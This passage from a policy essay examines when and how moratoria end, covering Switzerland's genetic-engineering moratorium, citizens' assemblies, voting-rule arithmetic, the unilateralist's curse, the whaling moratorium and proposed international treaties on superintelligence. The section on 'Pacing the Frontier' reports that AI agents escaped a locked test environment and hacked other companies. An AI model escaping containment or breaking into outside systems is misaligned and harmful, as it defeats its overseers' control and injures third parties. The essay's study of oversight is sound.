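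The most recent extension runs until the end of 2030. Swissinfo reports that the lower house backed it by 153 to 42 because a new law on plant breeding was not ready. The committee that drafted the bill wanted two more years, but the government asked for five, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. The reason for waiting has therefore changed from a lack of scientific evidence to a lack of legislation. Voters approved the moratorium for five years, and it will have lasted twenty-five by the time this extension ends.

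The extensions do not show that parliament defied the voters. Opponents could have forced a referendum on any of them by collecting 50,000 signatures but never did, perhaps because they expected to lose. Still, the absence of a referendum is weaker evidence of consent than a vote would be. A Swiss citizen who was 17 in 2005 will turn 42 before the current extension runs out without having voted on the moratorium.

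The Swiss did not necessarily ignore the science when they extended their moratorium after research had found little risk. In Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering*, the environment minister, Albert Rösti, defends the extensions on the grounds that older genetic modification "has not delivered what was promised". If the crops offered Swiss farmers little, they lost little by waiting, and even a small risk or a modest preference for farms without the crops could justify the delay. The research programme could measure harm to insects and soil, but not how much consumers should value having farms without these crops.

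Gene editing may increase the disadvantages of waiting. The industry association scienceindustries warns that Switzerland is falling behind now that England and the EU have relaxed their rules for newer breeding techniques. It considers the Swiss government's draft law too strict. According to naturalsciences.ch, the draft would require an environmental risk assessment for every plant bred with these techniques, and consumers would have to be able to recognise the products. Campaigners for strict rules have a popular initiative on food protection, which could lead to another vote on the subject.

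### Can a mini-public decide for everyone else?

Some reformers would let a mini-public make binding decisions. This seems to solve the problem of ignorant voters, because the members have time to study the evidence and no campaign to finance. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that everyone else would have to defer blindly to the members.

Lafont argues that because deliberation changes people's minds, as it did on the prostate cancer jury, the members no longer share the opinions of the people they are supposed to represent. Citizens who stayed at home might have changed their minds too, but if the members split 70 to 30, those citizens can't know which side they would have joined, and they can't vote the members out.

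Mark Warren and John Gastil, two scholars of deliberation, argued in 2015 that citizens already rely on people they trust, because nobody can study every issue. They said a mini-public deserves more trust than most, since its members have no careers or donors to protect. Lafont replies that trusting a political party is different, because voters choose a party whose values they share and can abandon it when it disappoints them, whereas they know nothing about the values of forty strangers picked by lot.

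The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends selection by lot as a form of equality, because everyone has the same chance of serving. That makes the selection fair, but it is little consolation to the millions who are not selected and must live with a risk they oppose.

Lafont's objection does not apply if the mini-public only advises and the public then votes. In 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly voted by 64% to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, and the next year 66% of voters chose to repeal the country's constitutional ban. Voters don't always accept an assembly's recommendation. In British Columbia, an assembly voted 146 to 7 in 2004 to recommend a new electoral system. The proposal won 57.7% in a referendum the next year, just short of the 60% it needed, and only 39% when the province voted again in 2009.

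Lafont supports using mini-publics to show other citizens which of their opinions might not hold up under scrutiny. An assembly could publish its reasons for ending or continuing a moratorium some months before a referendum or a vote in parliament. If the assembly and the public still disagreed after a proper debate, anyone who wanted to end the moratorium would need to persuade more people, and the assembly's reasons would be a good place to start.

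### One approval or two

The 2025 statement on superintelligence requires both experts and the public to approve ending the moratorium. A law could instead let either group end it alone. Simple arithmetic shows the trade-off between these rules.

Suppose experts would approve 10% of technologies that are not ready and reject 20% of those that are. The public knows less, so its error rates are 30% and 40%. If both groups must approve a technology to end the moratorium, and they make their mistakes independently, they would approve only 3% (0.1 × 0.3) of technologies that are not ready. But they would also approve only 48% (0.8 × 0.6) of those that are ready, so the moratorium would wrongly continue for the other 52%.

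| Who must approve | Moratorium ends too early | Moratorium wrongly continues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 10% | 20% |
| The public alone | 30% | 40% |
| Both | 3% | 52% |
| Either one | 37% | 8% |

Adding a public veto to the experts' decision prevents a moratorium from ending too early for 7 of every 100 technologies that are not ready, but it delays 32 more of every 100 that are ready. If a technology is equally likely to be ready or not, the veto is worth having only when ending too early is more than 32 / 7, or about 4.6, times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. That is doubtful for a modified crop that farmers could stop planting, but much easier to believe for a superintelligence that people could not switch off.

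The benefit shrinks if the groups are not independent. Suppose the public copies the experts half the time and otherwise makes up its own mind with the same error rates as before. Requiring both approvals would then end the moratorium too early in 6.5% of cases instead of 3%, and wrongly continue it in 36% instead of 52%. If the public always copied the experts, its veto would make no difference. Each group may also become careless because it expects the other to catch its mistakes. A panel might approve a doubtful technology because voters will have the last word, while voters assume the panel has dealt with safety.

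Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If people who want to end the moratorium can ask again every year, and each attempt has the same 3% chance of a mistaken double approval, the chance of at least one mistaken approval in ten years is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. If experts alone decide, the chance is about 65%. These figures are too high if a group that rejects bad evidence one year usually rejects it the next. A law could require a minimum interval between attempts, or new evidence before each one. But reviews should not be too rare, because they also correct wrongful delays.

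The calculation counts every public refusal of a ready technology as a mistake. That is reasonable if the public's vote is only evidence about safety. But someone who thinks people have a right to refuse a shared risk would not call an informed refusal a mistake, even if every expert considered the technology safe. On this view, the 52% in the table overstates the drawback of requiring both approvals, and better expert judgement could not replace the public's consent.

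The order of the approvals matters too. If the experts go first, voters can consider their findings and don't have to campaign over a technology the experts would reject. Experts can also check the evidence again after the vote, as they did for mitochondrial donation.

A law could also make a moratorium easier to restore than to lift, by requiring both approvals to lift it but letting either group bring it back. In England in 2022, one minister, Jacob Rees-Mogg, lifted the fracking moratorium with a written statement, and another, Grant Shapps, restored it the same way. Requiring a second approval to lift it would probably have stopped Rees-Mogg, since the geologists had not found what the 2019 condition required and the residents had not consented, but it need not have slowed Shapps.

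## When many countries must agree

A country's experts and voters could approve a technology that also puts the rest of the world at risk. National certification works when the harm stays inside the country that accepts it, as the tremors from English fracking did. A virus or an uncontrolled superintelligence could harm people in other countries, who would have had no say in the decision.

If every country decides for itself, the technology is most likely to go ahead where officials are most optimistic about it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that scientists who defer to national law only shift this problem from individuals to nations.

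### Whose experts and whose public?

Many of the people who best understand the most advanced AI systems work in the United States or China, often for companies that want to build more of them. An international panel chosen for knowledge would therefore give those two countries most of the seats, while a panel with equal numbers from every country would include many people who have never worked on such a system. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests starting with a survey of American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and how to address them. Finke expects contradictory answers and no clear majority at first, but the survey would still be useful because it would show which disagreements follow national lines.

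The public's views are harder to count across countries. India and China together have about 35% of the world's population, so they would have a large say in a worldwide popular vote. If each state had one vote instead, Nauru, with about 12,000 people, would count as much as India. Finke notes that most countries have hardly any polling on whether to limit AI, so there would also be little evidence of public opinion before a vote.

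Asking only the people most affected doesn't settle the matter either, because they may disagree. In *The Science and Politics of Moratoria*, Saleem Ali explains why he supports a moratorium on solar geoengineering but opposes one on deep-sea mining. Indigenous opposition stalled an early geoengineering experiment, whereas Nauru wants the revenue from mining. But Palau and Fiji, also in the Pacific, have called for a mining moratorium. Ali also thinks a moratorium is less necessary for seabed mining because an international authority already exists to regulate it. AI has no such body, so governments would have to create one and agree on its voting rule at the same time.

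### Ten states and one decision

Suppose any one of ten states can end a moratorium alone, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous technology safe. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one wrongly lifts the moratorium is therefore about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, *N* agents all want what is best for everyone, and each estimates the value of a project with some random error. If the true value *V* is negative, the chance that at least one agent thinks it is positive and goes ahead is

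1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*,

where *F*(*x*) is the chance that an agent's error is below *x*. If errors follow a bell curve and the project's harm equals one standard deviation of them, a lone agent would go ahead 16% of the time. With four agents the chance is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

Many people could have introduced the European rabbit to Australia, for example, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it. He reportedly said in 1859 that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

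Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If each of the ten states recognises a safe technology 90% of the time, all ten will do so only 35% of the time, and the moratorium will wrongly continue in the other 65% of cases. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused.

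Rules between these extremes do much better. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the states' judgements are linked, with all ten relying on one shared assessment half the time and judging separately otherwise. The shared assessment is as accurate as any single state's.

| States that must agree | Dangerous technology released | Safe technology released | Dangerous, with shared assessment | Safe, with shared assessment |
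|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% | Almost 100% | 38% | 95% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.01% | 99.8% | 5% | 95% |
| 8 of 10 | Under 0.0001% | 93% | 5% | 91% |
| 10 of 10 | Under 0.0001% | 35% | 5% | 62% |

If the states judge independently, a simple majority is almost perfect. In the more realistic columns, where they rely on a shared assessment, requiring ten votes instead of six gives essentially no extra protection, because a mistake in that assessment misleads all ten states at once. The higher threshold also blocks many more safe technologies. Governments that fear a mistaken release would gain more by paying for a second, separate assessment than by demanding more votes.

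The calculation also assumes that states vote according to what they think is safe. A state whose companies lead the field may vote to resume because it expects to profit, and one with no AI industry may vote to continue the moratorium because it has little to lose by waiting. A voting rule can't remove these motives, but a majority rule stops any single state from deciding the matter.

Countries also have to agree on which states should vote. A vote among those able to build the technology is easy to organise, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg think it would be biased. A country that thought superintelligence too dangerous and never developed the capacity would have no vote, while the enthusiasts would. They also describe a nation that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Excluding it seems fair, since only the others are giving up some freedom, but then the vote does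 not restrain the state most likely to cause trouble.

A reply called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes that acting alone is a problem, and Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg answer that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that some rashness was a useful correction, and that scientists today are under much less pressure to conform. That answer is speculative, and a better reason to restrain mavericks here is that society can benefit from many bold experiments only if it survives the ones that fail.

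### The whaling moratorium

The whaling moratorium shows how a supermajority rule works over several decades. By the mid-twentieth century, whalers had hunted most commercial stocks to collapse. In 1946 fifteen whaling nations signed a convention that created the International Whaling Commission to set catch limits, with advice from a Scientific Committee. Changing a limit requires three-quarters of the votes cast. According to Herzog and Parson, the commission ignored its scientists and set the limits too high through the 1960s.

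Countries opposed to whaling then joined, and by 1982 the commission had 37 members. That year they voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986. The measure needed 24 of the 32 votes cast. Supporters argued that some species might die out, that the population data were poor and that whaling was cruel. Better data could answer the first two arguments but not the one about cruelty.

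As part of the decision, the commission promised to assess the moratorium's effects on whale stocks by 1990 and consider setting other limits. It did not commit to lifting the moratorium if the stocks turned out to be healthy.

The Scientific Committee reported in 1990 that whalers could sustainably take some stocks under quotas. It also developed a way to calculate safe catches, called the Revised Management Procedure:

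1. Scientists estimate the size of a stock from surveys at sea and state how uncertain the estimate is.
2. They combine it with the record of past catches.
3. A formula turns these figures into a catch limit, which is lower when the uncertainty is greater.
4. If the stock appears to be below 54% of its size before whaling, the limit is zero.

The scientists addressed the complaint about poor data by testing the procedure on whale populations simulated over a hundred years, including cases where the data were wrong. The commission still declined to adopt the procedure in 1993, and the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest.

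A year later the commission accepted the procedure, but the moratorium continued. Members now wanted a wider scheme of inspectors and observers to make sure that whalers obeyed the limits the procedure produced. They had good reason, since Russian scientists had recently revealed that Soviet fleets had secretly killed over 100,000 more whales than they reported.

Talks on the inspection scheme reached an impasse in 2006. Some members, including Australia, opposed commercial whaling under any controls, so even an agreement on inspections might not have ended the moratorium. That same year, a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary passed by 33 votes to 32. The declaration's supporters would have needed 49 of those 65 votes to change the catch limits.

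Whaling states had other ways to avoid the moratorium. The convention exempts a member from a decision if it objects within 90 days, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all did so. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its objection. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure, then killed thousands of whales under an exception for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium, which some members consider invalid.

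Japan proposed a limited return to commercial whaling in 2018, but the International Whaling Commission rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the commission the next year, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

Whaling states see this as a broken promise. The convention they signed was meant to develop the industry in an orderly way and to base catch limits on science. They waited for the scientific work, which supported some whaling, and their opponents then made other demands. In their view, these opponents could not have won a permanent ban in 1982, so they got one by calling it temporary.

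Opponents of whaling reply that the commission promised a review and held one. The industry had nearly wiped out several species and lied about its catches, so members were entitled to insist on inspectors before whaling resumed. Opponents can also point out that whalers kill far fewer whales than they did before 1986. The opponents never hid their view that killing whales was wrong.

Both readings are accurate but incomplete. The commission kept to the wording of its promise, but that wording gave whaling states reason to expect that evidence about stocks would settle the matter, which it never could for many voting members. The commission should have stated in its 1982 decision whether cruelty alone was enough reason to continue the moratorium. Because it did not, the whaling states learned that meeting a condition might earn them nothing. A government that remembers the case may object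 to the next moratorium as soon as it is adopted.

The whaling commission could tolerate a few defectors because a Norwegian hunt does not endanger whales near Australia. An agreement on superintelligence could not let members opt out by objecting, as the commission does, if a single project could harm everybody.

### Exit terms in proposed AI treaties

Existing treaties offer little guidance on how an AI agreement should end. Finke examined eight, mostly on weapons and the environment, and found none that ends once a defined goal is met. Their terms for ending deal mainly with states that want to leave early. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, let any signatory end it for everybody after a minimum term. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

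The most detailed AI proposal is the one by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would last indefinitely. In their commentary they list conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions:

- Researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
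- There is an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A single, globally monitored project develops AI with due caution.

The treaty article on duration contains none of these conditions. In practice, the agreement would end when its executive council amended it, which would require every council member to agree. All parties could attend a review conference every three years, but only the council could change the text. The council's two founding members, the United States and China, might remain its only members, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

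A council of two does fairly well in the earlier calculation. If each member is right nine times out of ten, the two would release a dangerous technology 1% of the time and a safe one 81% of the time. They are also rivals with separate intelligence services, so their judgements may be more independent than those of close allies. But if both expected to gain from superintelligence, they could be tempted to lift the prohibition at the expense of the other four-fifths of humanity, who would have no vote.

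Under the draft, a state could withdraw by giving 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards, the remaining members could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes to stop it building a superintelligence. These terms go much further than ordinary withdrawal clauses, and the draft's reason is that one departure could start a race.

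Finke proposes an agreement that would be easier to leave. It would cap the computing power used in training and raise the cap in steps. A new international organisation would have five years to propose the conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state facing an emergency could withdraw on four months' notice. The fastest large AI data centre took roughly that long to build, so the state could respond before an outsider with a new data centre overtook it.

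The proposal acknowledges that nobody can yet write good conditions, and it assigns someone to write them. It is vulnerable to deadlock because the agreement ends after five years unless the parties extend it. A government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve the conditions if unanimity looks unlikely, which would help as long as the same group could also approve the extension.

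Finke also finds problems with simpler tests. If the limits ended on a known date, companies could prepare to expand the day after. If they ended after a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. A council of experts could judge the overall risk, but governments that weigh unemployment or extinction differently from the experts would be reluctant to let the council decide.

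ControlAI, which drafted the British bill, has a longer timetable. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, seeks a response to the risk of extinction that would hold for at least 20 years, with no promise that the prohibition would end then. Countries would first prevent superintelligence, then build a stable system of international oversight, and only then concentrate on the science needed to measure intelligence and to build powerful AI that people can control. This order makes sense if research is dangerous without institutions to supervise it. But the knowledge needed to end the prohibition would come late, when governments might have grown used to living without the technology.

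### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

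The signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter ask only that Washington back work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI development goes. They explain that society may need to buy time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* stresses that they want the ability to slow down later and are not calling for a slowdown now. The letter therefore doesn't need a condition for ending a slowdown, and it doesn't include one.

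The letter's modesty attracted people who would not sign stronger statements. Dean Ball, who had objected to the 2025 statement and now works at OpenAI, signed it and said that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as viemccoy, signed while promising to resist a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Such gates would amount to a de facto ban. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter plays down the danger. Soares thinks stronger security and oversight would achieve little against machines that improve themselves.

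Tools for verifying how much computing power each country uses for training would be useful for ending a moratorium as well as starting one. Governments could raise the limit by a small step and use the tools to check that no country exceeds it. Without such checks, the first relaxation might set off the race that the moratorium was meant to prevent. But the same tools could also enforce a permanent ban, so people who agree on the letter may still disagree completely about how to use them.

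Some proposals would slow development without stopping it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which companies would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Governments would have to keep agreeing on the speed, probably many times, rather than declare the whole technology safe on a particular day. Each decision would give the faster side another chance to ask for more speed.

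### A world body or the fastest state

Critics of these plans often fear an international tyranny, and the MIRI draft gives them some grounds. Its technical body would decide which AI research is legal, inspect data centres and could track where former AI researchers work. The results of its tests on AI models would be secret by default. Members could attack facilities in other countries, and the executive council would review afterwards whether the attack was justified.

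Since the council acts only by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection on its own territory, although the other would still have its spies and the draft's routine monitoring. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule: a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, so an accused country cannot block one alone.

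Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse. They expect that a private company would then build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but weaker if it is decades away, because the world would accept the inspections and secrecy now for protection it might not need for a long time, and officials rarely give up powers once they have them.

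Leaving the choice to the fastest state has the opposite fault, because the most confident competitor then sets the pace for everyone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause, and in 2026 Finke put the American lead at around seven months. A government that believes these estimates has little reason to stop alone, even if it thinks the technology is dangerous.

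Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is surely true, but a government that wants humanity to survive could still build such a system because it underestimated the risk. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, and a treaty has to restrain well-meaning but overly optimistic governments as well as malicious ones.

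More countries can have a say without each having a veto. Suppose that lifting the prohibition required agreement from the United States, China and any six of eight other states. If each judged independently and was right nine times out of ten, they would release a safe technology 78% of the time, compared with 81% if only the United States and China had to agree. The other states could still block a deal that suited only those two countries.

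A treaty could also make the body's most intrusive powers expire every few years unless members renewed them, while the prohibition continued. Members would then have to defend the surveillance regularly without putting the whole agreement at risk. But if the inspections lapsed, no member could be sure that the others were still obeying, and the prohibition might not last long.

Neither change would make the United States or China accept a vote it had lost. When Japan left the International Whaling Commission, the other members carried on much as before. But if either of the two leading AI powers left an AI treaty, the other would have to choose between racing it and trying to stop it by force.
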